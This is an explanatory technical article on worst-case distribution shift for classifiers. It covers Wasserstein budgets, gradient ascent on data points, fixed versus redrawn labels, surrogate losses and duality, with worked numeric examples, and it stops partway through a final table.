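# Worst-case distribution shift built by gradient ascent on data points: how an adversary moves samples to raise a classifier's loss

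## What does it mean to shift a distribution by moving its data points?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or scans into healthy and diseased. It learns from a sample of labelled examples. Later inputs often come from a different probability distribution than the sample, though designers usually assume the distribution will stay the same. For example, a hospital may start to admit older patients, a camera lens may get dirty, or borrowers may take on more debt. Such a change is called distribution shift, and in these cases the classifier makes more mistakes than it did in testing.

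Nobody knows in advance which shift will occur, so one approach is to construct the most damaging shift of a given size and measure the damage. The mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimization, a field between statistics and operations research. In the gradient-based version, an imagined adversary who knows the classifier treats each data point as a particle, a small lump of probability that can move, and pushes it in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. A budget limits the total movement.

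### The classifier and its loss

A binary classifier chooses between two labels, +1 and −1. It computes a score f(x) for each input x and predicts the label that matches the score's sign. A linear classifier computes f(x) = θ·x by multiplying each feature of x by its weight in the vector θ and adding the results. The inputs with score zero form the decision boundary.

The margin is the score multiplied by the true label y. It is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie, where the margin is zero, as an error.

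The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), turns a score into a probability between 0 and 1. Applied to the margin, it gives the probability that the model assigns to the true label. The standard training loss, the logistic loss, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

loss = log(1 + exp(−margin))

The loss is log 2, about 0.693, at a margin of zero. It falls towards zero as the margin grows, and it rises almost linearly as the margin becomes very negative.

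Take a linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1, and four data points that each carry a quarter of the probability:

| Margin | Probability of the true label | Logistic loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | wrong |
| 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.437 | right |
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | right |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | right |

The mean loss is about 0.543 and the error rate is one in four. The misclassified point accounts for about 60% of the total loss. Because θ has length 1, moving a point straight towards or away from the boundary changes its margin by exactly the distance moved, and moving it the same distance in any other direction changes the margin by less. The point with margin 0.6 is therefore 0.6 from the boundary.

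### Reweighting points and moving them

The empirical distribution of a sample assigns equal probability to each data point. An adversary can alter it by changing those probabilities or by moving the points.

Reweighting changes the weights of the points but not their positions. If the misclassified point in the example rises from a weight of 1/4 to 1/2, and the other three share the remainder equally, the mean loss rises from 0.543 to about 0.80 and the error rate doubles. Such a change is commonly measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum of q log(q/p) over all points, where p is a point's old weight and q its new one. In this example the divergence is about 0.144. The wider family of f-divergences uses other convex functions of the ratio q/p. An adversary who can only reweight these four points cannot push the mean loss above 1.313, the highest loss of any point in the sample,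 however large the budget.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain in their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that a distribution can have a finite Kullback-Leibler or Pearson chi-squared divergence from the sample only if it puts all its probability on the sample's own points. Total variation, another divergence in the same family, is an exception because it allows a limited share of the probability to move to any point, regardless of distance, although much of the literature adds a restriction that rules this out.

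Kullback-Leibler sets around the sample contain only distributions confined to the observed points, which matters when the data are continuous. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) explains that if the true distribution has a density, and so spreads its probability smoothly over a region, it lies outside every such set, whatever the sample. Sets based on movement contain both discrete and continuous distributions.

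When the adversary can move the points, the loss has no upper limit, because a misclassified point's loss keeps growing as the point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary. The adversary can also reach inputs that nobody has observed, such as a patient of 75 when the oldest in the sample is 70. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (Liang, 2022) contrasts this adversary with the one in boosting, a method that builds a strong predictor out of many weak ones. The boosting adversary changes only the weights of the examples, whereas Liang's moves the inputs themselves, possibly into regions where the classifier has learned nothing.

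Real shifts can both move data points and reweight them. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, distinguish data corruptions, which change the observed values, from sub-population shifts, which change how common each value is. Street noise in speech recognition is a data corruption, while a change in the demographics of a recommender system's users is a sub-population shift. Their measure applies separate penalties to moving a point and reweighting it, and making either penalty infinite leaves only the other kind of change. *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets* (2026), which studies neural networks that learn to hedge financial risk, instead sets separate limits on movement and reweighting. When the reweighting limit is zero, its model allows only movement, which is the setting for gradient ascent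 on data points.

### Shifts in the inputs and shifts in the labels

A labelled data point is a pair of input X and label Y, so a shift can affect either the inputs or the relation between inputs and labels. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, a hospital's patient population may get older while the risk of disease at each age stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, for instance because a new vaccine lowers the risk at every age. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which studies models that track what students know, describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a supervised model is trained to estimate.

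This division is hard to apply once inputs leave the region that the sample covers. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a distribution determines label probabilities only in regions where it places some probability. Elsewhere, any values are consistent with the distribution, so the usual formula for the size of a concept shift can return any number. They instead pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare the label probabilities within each pair.

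When a data point is moved to a place where the sample has no data, the sample doesn't determine its label there. The analyst has to decide whether the point keeps its original label (a fixed-label adversary) or gets a new one drawn from the true conditional distribution of labels at its new location (a redrawn-label adversary).

### Measuring the movement

The Wasserstein distance puts a number on how far one distribution is from another. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan states how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. For an order p of 1 or more,

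W_p = the smallest possible value of (average of distance^p)^(1/p)

with the average over all the sand and the minimum over all plans. W_1 is the average distance travelled, W_2 the root of the average squared distance. W_∞ counts only the longest journey in the plan and ignores how much sand makes it.

Three equally weighted points lie on a line at 0, 4 and 10. One adversary moves each point by 1, to 1, 5 and 11. Another moves only the last point, by 3, to 13.

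| Shift | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every point moves by 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One point moves by 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two shifts are the same size under W_1. Higher orders give more weight to long moves, so the shift that moves one point by 3 and leaves the other two in place has a W_2 of the square root of (0 + 0 + 9)/3, or about 1.73.

Because the definition takes the smallest value over all plans, the distance between the original and shifted distributions can be less than the distance an adversary actually moved the points, but never more. Suppose two equally weighted points, at 0 and 1, become points at 1 and 2. One plan moves both points by 1. Another leaves the point at 1 in place and moves the point at 0 to 2. Both plans have an average distance of 1, so they give the same value under W_1. Under W_2, the first plan gives 1 and the second about 1.41, so the W_2 distance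 is 1 even if the adversary used the second plan.

Kuhn and colleagues prove that, for any two distributions, W_p never decreases as p increases, so a fixed budget is most permissive under W_1 and strictest under W_∞. With four equally weighted points and a budget of 0.5, the distances moved can add up to 2 under W_1, and the squared distances can add up to 1 under W_2. If only one point moves, it can travel 2 under W_1 and 1 under W_2. Under W_∞, no point can move more than 0.5, but all four can move that far at once.

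### The adversary's problem

The adversary looks for the distribution that gives the classifier the highest expected loss among all those within the budget. Write P_n for the empirical distribution of the n data points, Q for a candidate shifted distribution and ε for the budget. The problem is then

maximise E_Q[log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))] over all Q with W_p(P_n, Q) ≤ ε

where E_Q is the average over inputs x and labels y from Q. The classifier f does not change during the search. A distribution that solves the problem is a worst-case distribution. Where no maximum exists, because the loss creeps up towards a limit that no single distribution attains, the name covers one that comes close. An equivalent approach, the penalty form, charges a price for movement in place of the cap.

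Le and colleagues keep the labels fixed by making the distance between points with different labels infinite, so no plan within the allowed distance can change a label. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021) do the same in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*. The adversary can also split the mass at a data point. Half of it may stay in place while the other half moves, and under W_1 a small enough fraction can move any distance.

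Mehrabi and colleagues point out that with p = ∞ the problem coincides with the standard adversarial attack on individual inputs. This pointwise attack allows every input the same maximum displacement and moves each one to the position within that limit where the loss is highest. For finite p the attack is distributional, because the points share one budget and the adversary can move some of them less in order to move others further. In the four-point example with a budget of 0.5, a distributional attacker can move the point at margin 3 by less than 0.5 and the point at −1 by more, which a pointwise attacker cannot do.

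This adversary has the sample and the full model, so it can compute the gradient of the loss at any input, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Mehrabi and colleagues stress that it picks the shift after seeing both the classifier and the data distribution. Shifts caused by dirty lenses or ageing populations are not chosen in this way.

### Why compute a worst case

A first use is the stress test, which began in finance, where regulators ask what a given shock would do to a bank. Monteiro and Loubes (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations*, apply it to classifiers. They suggest raising the debt-to-income ratio of applicants in a credit-risk model, or the age of patients in a diagnostic one. Their method picks a new average for a feature and finds the distribution with that average that is closest to the data in W_2.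 To reach it, every record moves by the same amount along that feature. On a data set of 48,842 people, raising the average level of education led the models to predict an income above $50,000 for more of them. The test needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients. It tracks the share of positive predictions rather than accuracy, because the moved records have no true labels.

In that procedure the analyst chooses how the data move, whereas the adversary moves them in whatever way most raises the loss, so the solution can reveal weaknesses that the analyst did not think to look for. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) therefore treats the maximisation as a way to construct a distribution, while much of the earlier work sought only the worst-case value or a robust decision. It describes the solution by a transport map, a function that sends each original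 input to its shifted position. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a neural network as this map, and mention power grids and medical prediction as systems that need this kind of test. Blanchet and colleagues instead fix an unacceptable level of loss and compute the smallest perturbation that produces it. A model is more stable if this perturbation is larger.

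The worst-case value is also an upper bound on the classifier's expected loss under any distribution within the budget, and computing it requires no data from the new setting. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) applies the same logic to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. It draws a Wasserstein ball around a distribution of tasks and requires good performance on every distribution inside. However, the guarantee does not cover shifts beyond the budget. Real shifts also often do not follow the worst-case direction, as *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes, so a model may do far better than this bound.

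Finally, developers can train against the adversary. The learner chooses θ to minimize the worst-case loss, and the adversary recomputes the shift for each new θ. Each round requires solving the inner problem of finding the worst-case shift, at least approximately. With a large model and many data points, the gradient of the loss is the most practical guide to where each point should go.

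## Which way does the loss gradient push each point?

The gradient of the loss with respect to an input x is a vector whose entries give the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. Its length is the rate at which the loss rises in the steepest direction. The adversary computes this gradient with the weights held fixed, whereas training uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the weights.

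### A linear classifier with fixed labels

Suppose that a point keeps its label wherever it goes. The formulas are shorter if y is 1 for a positive label and 0 for a negative one, instead of +1 and −1. The logistic loss then takes the form

loss = log(1 + exp(f)) − y f

and has the same values as before. The derivative of log(1 + exp(f)) with respect to the score f is σ(f), and the derivative of y f is y. Since f = θ·x, the gradient of the score with respect to x is θ, and the chain rule gives

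gradient = (σ(f) − y) θ

Here σ(f) is the model's probability for the positive label. For a positive point, σ(f) − y is minus the probability of the negative label, so the particle moves opposite to θ, towards lower scores. For a negative point, σ(f) − y is σ(f), so the particle moves in the direction of θ, towards higher scores. Every particle therefore moves in a straight line parallel to θ, towards scores that favour the wrong label. If particles follow their gradients, each one's speed is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, multiplied by the length of θ.

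In the four-point example θ has length 1, so the speed is just the probability of the wrong label:

| Margin | Speed | Margin after a step of 0.1 times the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.731 | −1.073 |
| 0.6 | 0.354 | 0.565 |
| 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.769 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 2.995 |

The misclassified point moves about 15 times as fast as the point at margin 3. The step raises the mean loss from 0.543 to 0.562, and about 70% of that rise comes from the misclassified point.

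Moving along θ raises the loss most if the limit is on straight-line distance. If the limit instead applies to each feature separately, the loss rises most when every feature changes by the full amount allowed, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for logistic regression, because the gradient has the same direction everywhere, but only approximate for a neural network. On a logistic regression model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Small changes add up across features. With n features whose weights have average absolute size m, changing each feature by ε can shift the score by εmn.

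### Labels redrawn at the new position

Liang works out the gradient for a redrawn-label adversary under the assumption that the truth is itself a logistic model with weights θ*, so the probability of a positive label at x is σ(θ*·x). The adversary now raises the loss averaged over the labels that could occur at x:

expected loss = log(1 + exp(θ·x)) − σ(θ*·x)(θ·x)

This is the earlier loss with the label y replaced by its probability. Moving x changes both factors of the product on the right, so by the product rule

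gradient = (σ(θ·x) − σ(θ*·x)) θ − σ′(θ*·x)(θ·x) θ*

where σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is the slope of the sigmoid, which peaks at 0.25 when z is zero.

The part along θ is the average of the fixed-label gradients over the labels that could occur at the point's current position. It pushes the score up where the model overestimates the probability of a positive label and down where the model underestimates it. It is zero where the model's probability is correct.

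The part of the gradient along θ* exists because the label probabilities change as the point moves. It always lowers the true probability of the label that the model predicts. If the prediction is probably right, the point moves towards places where the two labels are closer to equally likely, and if it is probably wrong, the point moves to where the prediction is even less likely to be right.

For example, suppose a lender's model predicts repayment from income and ignores debt, but debt matters as much as income. With both features measured relative to the average applicant, θ = (1, 0) and θ* = (1, −1). An applicant with income 1 and debt 2 has a model score of 1 and a true score of −1, so the model predicts a 0.731 chance of repayment when the true chance is 0.269. The mistake part of the gradient is 0.462 × (1, 0), and the label part is −0.197 × (1, −1). They add up to about (0.265, 0.197),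 so the adversary raises both income and debt. Higher income raises the predicted chance of repayment, and higher debt lowers the true chance without changing the prediction.

A fixed-label adversary never changes debt in this example, because the model gives debt no weight. The gradient is (−0.269, 0) if the applicant repaid and (0.731, 0) if the applicant defaulted. Fixed-label ascent on a linear model therefore cannot reveal that the model ignores a feature that matters.

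### The same point, pushed in opposite directions

The difference between the two conventions is clearest when the model is perfect (θ = θ*). The mistake part is then zero, and the redrawn-label gradient is −σ′(s) s θ, where s is the score. The table lists the number that multiplies θ under each convention for the four points of the running example, assuming that all have positive labels. A negative number means that the score falls.

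| Score | Fixed label | Redrawn label |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.731 | +0.197 |
| 0.6 | −0.354 | −0.137 |
| 0.8 | −0.310 | −0.171 |
| 3 | −0.047 | −0.136 |

The two adversaries push the point at −1 in opposite directions. The point has a positive label, which only 27% of inputs with that score have. The adversary that keeps the label fixed pushes the point towards a lower score, where a positive label is even less likely and the loss is higher. The other adversary redraws the label, so the current one doesn't matter. Since the model's predicted probabilities are correct, the expected loss is highest at the decision boundary, where the label is hardest to predict, and this adversary pushes the point towards zero.

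Under redrawn labels, the point at 3 also moves nearly three times as fast as it does under fixed labels, and the point at 0.6 moves at about the same speed. The redrawn-label speed peaks at 0.224, at a distance of about 1.54 from the boundary, and falls to zero both at the boundary and far from it.

Shifting points toward inputs that are harder to predict therefore raises even a perfect classifier's loss. Liang contrasts this with regression, where the model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error. There the noise is equally large everywhere, so once θ = θ* the gradient is zero and the points don't move.

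### Which convention fits which situation

Keeping labels fixed makes sense when the adversary's moves represent corrupted measurements. A dirty lens changes the photograph of a mole but not the diagnosis. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the corrupted-instance definition, in which the classifier sees an altered input and has to recover the true label of the original. They distinguish it from an error-region definition, which compares the prediction with the true label at the new position, as a redrawn-label adversary does.

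Keeping labels fixed also makes sense when people game a classifier. A spammer who rewords an email is still sending spam. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) credits Hardt and colleagues with formalizing this behaviour in 2016. In their model, people the classifier rejects change their features, at a cost, without changing their true labels.

Redrawn labels suit covariate shifts, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients, and cases where people actually improve. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of classifiers that people respond to strategically, gives the example of a student who studies more to pass an admission threshold and becomes a better candidate as a result. The papers it covers call a feature causal if changing it changes the outcome, and a proxy otherwise. A label should change when a causal feature moves but not when a proxy does.

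Sorting features this way requires knowledge that analysts often lack. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) avoids the problem by evaluating the observed label probability at each person's new features, so gaming and improvement can both occur in one model. It must assume that the observed relation between features and labels still holds after people deliberately change their features. For instance, if good borrowers happen to own landline telephones, this rule would treat someone who installs one as a better borrower.

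The two conventions also assume different kinds of shift. A fixed-label adversary leaves the overall share of positive labels unchanged but alters which inputs go with which label, so it creates concept shift. Liang points out that the best possible classifier then changes as the points move, so he holds P(Y|X) constant and lets only the inputs move.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018), Suggala, Prasad and colleagues object to fixed labels because the true label may change within the allowed distance. The usual definition would then penalize a classifier for correctly predicting the new label. They show images from earlier work by Sharif and colleagues in which small perturbations changed what the picture showed. Their definition counts only moves that don't change the label given by a reference classifier, such as human vision. For gradient ascent, this amounts to following the fixed-label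 gradient and stopping where the true label would change.

With that restriction, and with the best possible classifier as the reference, they prove that the most accurate classifier also minimizes the combined loss, so accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Without the restriction, the same result needs a margin condition, which requires that almost no input lie within the allowed distance of a place where the true label flips. The objection is therefore strongest when the budget is large compared with the gap between the classes. When the gap is wide, the fixed label is also the true label at the new position, so the choice of convention hardly matters for counting errors.

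When the input determines the true label, a perfect classifier makes no errors under the error-region definition, wherever the inputs are moved. It can still score badly under fixed labels, as Diochnos and colleagues and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) observe. The 2023 paper adds that if the adversary can move a point anywhere, the classifier with the lowest fixed-label risk gives every input the same label.

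Fixed labels can also overstate a classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues study rules that return "yes" only if every feature on a list is present, with each feature present or absent at random. If a learned rule lists 20 features and the true rule lists 4, changing the learned rule's prediction takes about 10 feature flips on average, but reaching an input that it gets wrong takes at most 5. The fixed-label measure, which counts the flips needed to change the prediction, also grows with the length of the learned rule.

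Most attacks fix the labels because the true labels of moved points are unknown. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the error-region definition is usually impossible to measure for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues describe training on moved points as asking for labels at new places and getting copies of nearby labels. An analyst who wants redrawn labels has to estimate the true probabilities with a second model. Using the classifier under test instead would set θ* = θ and remove the mistake part of the gradient, so the adversary would look only for inputs about which the classifier is uncertain.

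In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) consider labelled data from one source and unlabelled inputs from another. They use the label probabilities from the first source as a reference point for the new inputs, but allow the true labels to depart from it by a set amount. Their adversary reweights the data instead of moving points. One cannot confirm from the unlabelled inputs alone that the set amount is large enough.

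### Several classes and neural networks

A linear classifier with more than two classes has a weight vector θ_k for each class k. It computes a score z_k = θ_k·x, called a logit, for every class and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_k) by the sum of all of them. With true class y, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −log p_y = −z_y + log(sum over k of exp(z_k))

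The derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k, minus 1 if k is the true class. Therefore

gradient = sum over k of (p_k − t_k) θ_k

where t_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As in the two-class case, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the true one, times the weights. With only two classes, θ is the difference between the two weight vectors, and the formula reduces to (σ(f) − y) θ.

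Suppose the model gives the true class A a probability of 0.6 and the classes B and C probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient is −0.4 θ_A + 0.3 θ_B + 0.1 θ_C, which equals 0.3(θ_B − θ_A) + 0.1(θ_C − θ_A). The particle moves away from the true class and towards each of the other classes in proportion to that class's probability. The probabilities change as it moves, so its path can bend, whereas with two classes it is always straight. Goodfellow and colleagues note that one perturbation usually cannot line up with the weight vectors of all the classes, so treating each output as if an attacker could perturb it independently overestimates the damage.

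When labels are redrawn from the true class probabilities q_k(x), these probabilities replace the t_k, and the gradient gains another term, −Σ_k log p_k ∇q_k. With two classes and true probabilities that follow a logistic model, this term is the same as the label term Liang derived.

In a neural network, a logit is no longer a fixed weight vector times the input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general formula:

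gradient = sum over k of (p_k − t_k) × (gradient of z_k with respect to x)

In a multilayer network, the gradient of each class's logit replaces that class's weight vector, and it depends on where the point is. The chain rule expresses this gradient as a product of one factor per layer. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes training gradients, multiplies these factors from the output back to the input.

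The direction can vary between points even in a small network such as f(x) = max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂), which has two hidden units. At (1, −1) only the x₁ unit is active, and the gradient of f is (1, 0). At (−1, 1) only the x₂ unit is active, and the gradient is (0, −1). At (1, 1) both units are active, and the gradient is (1, −1). Points of the same class can therefore move in different directions, whereas under a linear model they all move in parallel. At (−1, −1) both units are off and the gradient is zero, so a point there doesn't move, whatever loss the adversary uses.

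### Faint gradients and other losses

The logistic gradient is small at points the model classifies correctly with high confidence. At margin 3 the speed is 0.047, and at margin 10 it is about 0.00005. In exact arithmetic the gradient still has a direction however small it is, but the standard 32-bit format rounds a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. A program that computes the probability of the true label and subtracts 1 therefore gets a gradient of exactly zero once the margin passes about 17.

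Training makes zero gradients more likely. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that minimizing cross-entropy drives the probability of the correct class towards 1, and reports attacks that failed because the gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in classifiers that read marks on ballot papers, even though nobody had added a defence to them.

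The scale of the logits also affects the speed. Multiplying θ by 10 changes no prediction, but it multiplies every margin by 10. The speed of the point with original margin 0.6 then falls from 0.354 to 0.025. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published image classifier by dividing its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 before attacking it. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry at correctly classified images was zero, and the attack barely worked. Dividing the logits left the model's decisions unchanged but gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

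An attacker can avoid the problem by choosing a surrogate loss whose gradient doesn't fade. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, is zero for margins above 1 and grows linearly below that. The margin loss is minus the margin or, with several classes, the highest rival logit minus the true class's logit. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) proposes a probability margin loss, which takes the same difference between probabilities instead of logits. The table gives each point's speed in the running example under fixed labels, where m is the margin.

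| Loss | Formula | m = −1 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.8 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−m)) | 0.731 | 0.354 | 0.310 | 0.047 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Margin | −m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability margin | σ(−m) − σ(m) | 0.393 | 0.458 | 0.428 | 0.090 |
| Rectified margin | min(0, −m) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a two-class linear model, all these losses push a given point in the same direction, if they push it at all, but with different strengths. The logistic loss pushes hardest on the point that is already misclassified, the probability margin pushes hardest on points near the boundary, and the margin loss pushes all points equally. The hinge loss doesn't move the point at margin 3.

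With more classes, the directions differ too. In the example with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, cross-entropy pushes the point towards both B and C, while the margin loss pushes it only towards B. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) studies attacks that steer an input towards a chosen class. It finds that the gradient of the logit gap with respect to the network's last-layer features is the difference between two class weight vectors. This gradient stays constant, whereas the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds.

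The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so Croce and Hein divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. The result is called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. In tests on many defended image classifiers, attacks using the margin loss did up to 21% worse than attacks using DLR on individual models, and never more than 5% better. DLR needs at least three classes, but a ballot mark is either present or absent, so *Busting the Paper Ballot* drops the denominator and uses the margin loss.

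The loss in the last row of the table gives misclassified points no push. It is a two-class version of the rectified DLR loss, which Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) designed in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* for distributional attacks, where all points share one budget. They argue that moving a point that is already misclassified wastes budget if the aim is to cause more errors. In their experiments, rectified DLR outperformed both cross-entropy and ordinary DLR.

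## How far does each point move under a given budget?

The gradient determines each point's direction and speed but not how far it moves. In a pointwise attack on a linear classifier with fixed labels, every point moves the full distance ε. In a distributional attack, the points share a budget, so the best distance for one point depends on how much the loss would rise if others used that part of the budget instead. The usual solution is to penalize movement. The adversary can then optimize each point separately and adjust the penalty until the moves fit the budget.

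### A price on movement

When labels are fixed and the order p is finite, the budget requires the average of distance^p to be at most ε^p. Suppose each move also incurs a penalty of γ × distance^p / p, where γ ≥ 0 sets the penalty's strength. (Dividing by p keeps the later formulas short.) Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give a short argument that every such γ yields an upper limit on the loss the adversary can cause.

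Take any transport plan within the budget. Its average payment is at most γε^p/p. Adding that amount to the expected loss and subtracting the actual payments therefore cannot lower the total:

expected loss ≤ γε^p/p + average of (loss at the new position − payment)

The right-hand side can only grow if all the mass at each point goes to the position with the highest loss after payment:

expected loss ≤ γε^p/p + (1/n) × sum over i of max over x of [loss(x, y_i) − γ |x − x_i|^p / p]

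The right side no longer depends on the plan, so this upper bound holds for every distribution within the budget. It also holds for every value of the movement penalty, so we can choose the value that makes the bound lowest.

The duality theorem states that the lowest upper bound, taken over all penalties on movement, equals the worst-case loss. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* by constructing distributions whose expected loss comes arbitrarily close to that bound. If the best moves use less than the budget, the penalty is too high and reducing it lowers the bound. If they exceed the budget, increasing the penalty lowers the bound. At the best penalty, the moves normally use exactly the budget. The moved points then form a distribution the adversary is allowed to use, and both inequalities become equalities.

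A point may have two equally good positions, one near and one far, so that the total transport cost jumps as the penalty on movement changes. The adversary then has to split the point's mass between the two positions. The gain may also keep improving as mass moves further away, so that no best distribution exists. Both complications occur in the four-point example, the first under W_2 with a large budget and the second under W_1.

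The theorem replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number, plus a separate maximisation for each data point. The bound is a convex function of that number, so even a crude search finds the minimum. The two proofs appeared within days of each other. Blanchet and Murthy allow movement to be measured by functions other than powers of a distance, and they remark that the other proof seems to require a space in which closed balls are compact. That condition holds when each data point is a finite list of features.

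Moving a point uses budget in proportion to distance^p. Gao and Kleywegt show that if the loss grows faster than this, the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive budget. The exponential loss exp(−margin), for example, has an infinite worst case at every finite p. The logistic loss grows only linearly, so its worst case is finite for every p.

Blanchet and Murthy also show that if the optimal Lagrange multiplier on the budget is positive, an optimal plan uses the whole budget. If the multiplier is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to places where the loss is at its maximum. Under fixed labels, the logistic loss of a linear classifier has no maximum, so the multiplier is always positive. For a redrawn-label adversary facing a perfect linear classifier, the multiplier can be zero, because the expected loss peaks at log 2 on the decision boundary. In the example, the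 points' root-mean-square distance from the boundary is about 1.66, so with a larger W_2 budget this adversary moves every point to the boundary and has budget left over.

### Fixing the price instead of the budget

In the penalty form, the analyst chooses the penalty weight, and the resulting moves determine the budget. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses this form because the problem with a prescribed budget is intractable for deep networks. The paper's budget caps the average transport cost rather than its square root, so with squared distance it corresponds to ε², not ε.

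For the running example under W_2, with fixed labels, the calculation gives the following at three prices:

| Price | Root-mean-square move | Mean loss after the moves | Upper limit for a budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.265 | 0.897 |
| 1.053 | 0.50 | 0.784 | 0.784 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.653 | 0.845 |

All three upper limits are valid, but only the one at a penalty coefficient of 1.053 is tight. The other two coefficients give exact worst cases for different budgets. With a coefficient of 2, for example, the moved points form the worst-case distribution for a budget of 0.24. Running the penalty form once therefore gives the exact worst case at one budget, which isn't chosen in advance, and an upper limit at every other budget.

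### Why a high price makes the problem easy

Maximising the objective for each point can still be hard, because the loss may have many peaks. Sinha and colleagues observe that this difficulty disappears if the loss is smooth and the penalty for moving a point is γ/2 times the squared distance, with γ large enough. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most L, and subtracting the penalty lowers that curvature by γ. If γ exceeds L, the loss minus the penalty is concave with a single peak. Gradient ascent from the original point converges to that peak, and the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

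L is easy to find for logistic loss and a linear classifier. The gradient has size |θ| σ(−margin), where |θ| is the length of θ. Along θ, it changes at the rate |θ|² σ′(margin), and in every other direction at right angles to θ it doesn't change at all. Since σ′ is never more than 1/4, the condition is

γ > |θ|² / 4

In the example |θ| is 1, so each point has one best position at any penalty above 0.25. The best moves at a penalty of 0.25 use a budget of about 3.36, which is more than the distance from the boundary to the furthest point. Each point also has one best position at any smaller budget. A classifier with weights ten times as large would need a penalty 100 times as high.

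At the peak, the last bit of movement costs exactly as much as it gains:

γ × distance = size of the loss gradient at the new position

Each point therefore moves in proportion to the gradient at its destination. For small moves, this gradient is nearly the same as the one at the starting point, which leads to an explicit formula.

### A formula for small budgets

Write g_i for the size of the loss gradient at point i, and t_i for the distance it moves. If all the moves are short, the mean loss rises by about the average of g_i t_i. With cost distance^p / p, each point should move until g_i = γ t_i^(p−1). Define q by 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that 1/(p−1) equals q − 1. Solving for t_i and choosing γ so that the moves use exactly the budget gives

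t_i = ε (g_i / G)^(q−1), where G = (average of g_i^q)^(1/q)

and the mean loss rises by about εG.

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove that this is the correct rate for small budgets when p lies strictly between 1 and infinity. To first order, a single fixed shift of each point along its gradient does as well as any other distribution within the budget, including those that split points or move them at random. Bai and colleagues apply the theorem to image classifiers with fixed labels and use the formula for t_i as the step of their distributional attack.

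The exponent q − 1 determines how unevenly the adversary shares out the budget. Under W_∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so every point with a non-zero gradient moves equally far. Under W_2 the moves are proportional to the gradients. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the point with the steepest loss takes nearly everything. The moves for the running example at budget 0.5 are:

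| Order p | Margin −1 | Margin 0.6 | Margin 0.8 | Margin 3 | Forecast loss | Loss after the moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
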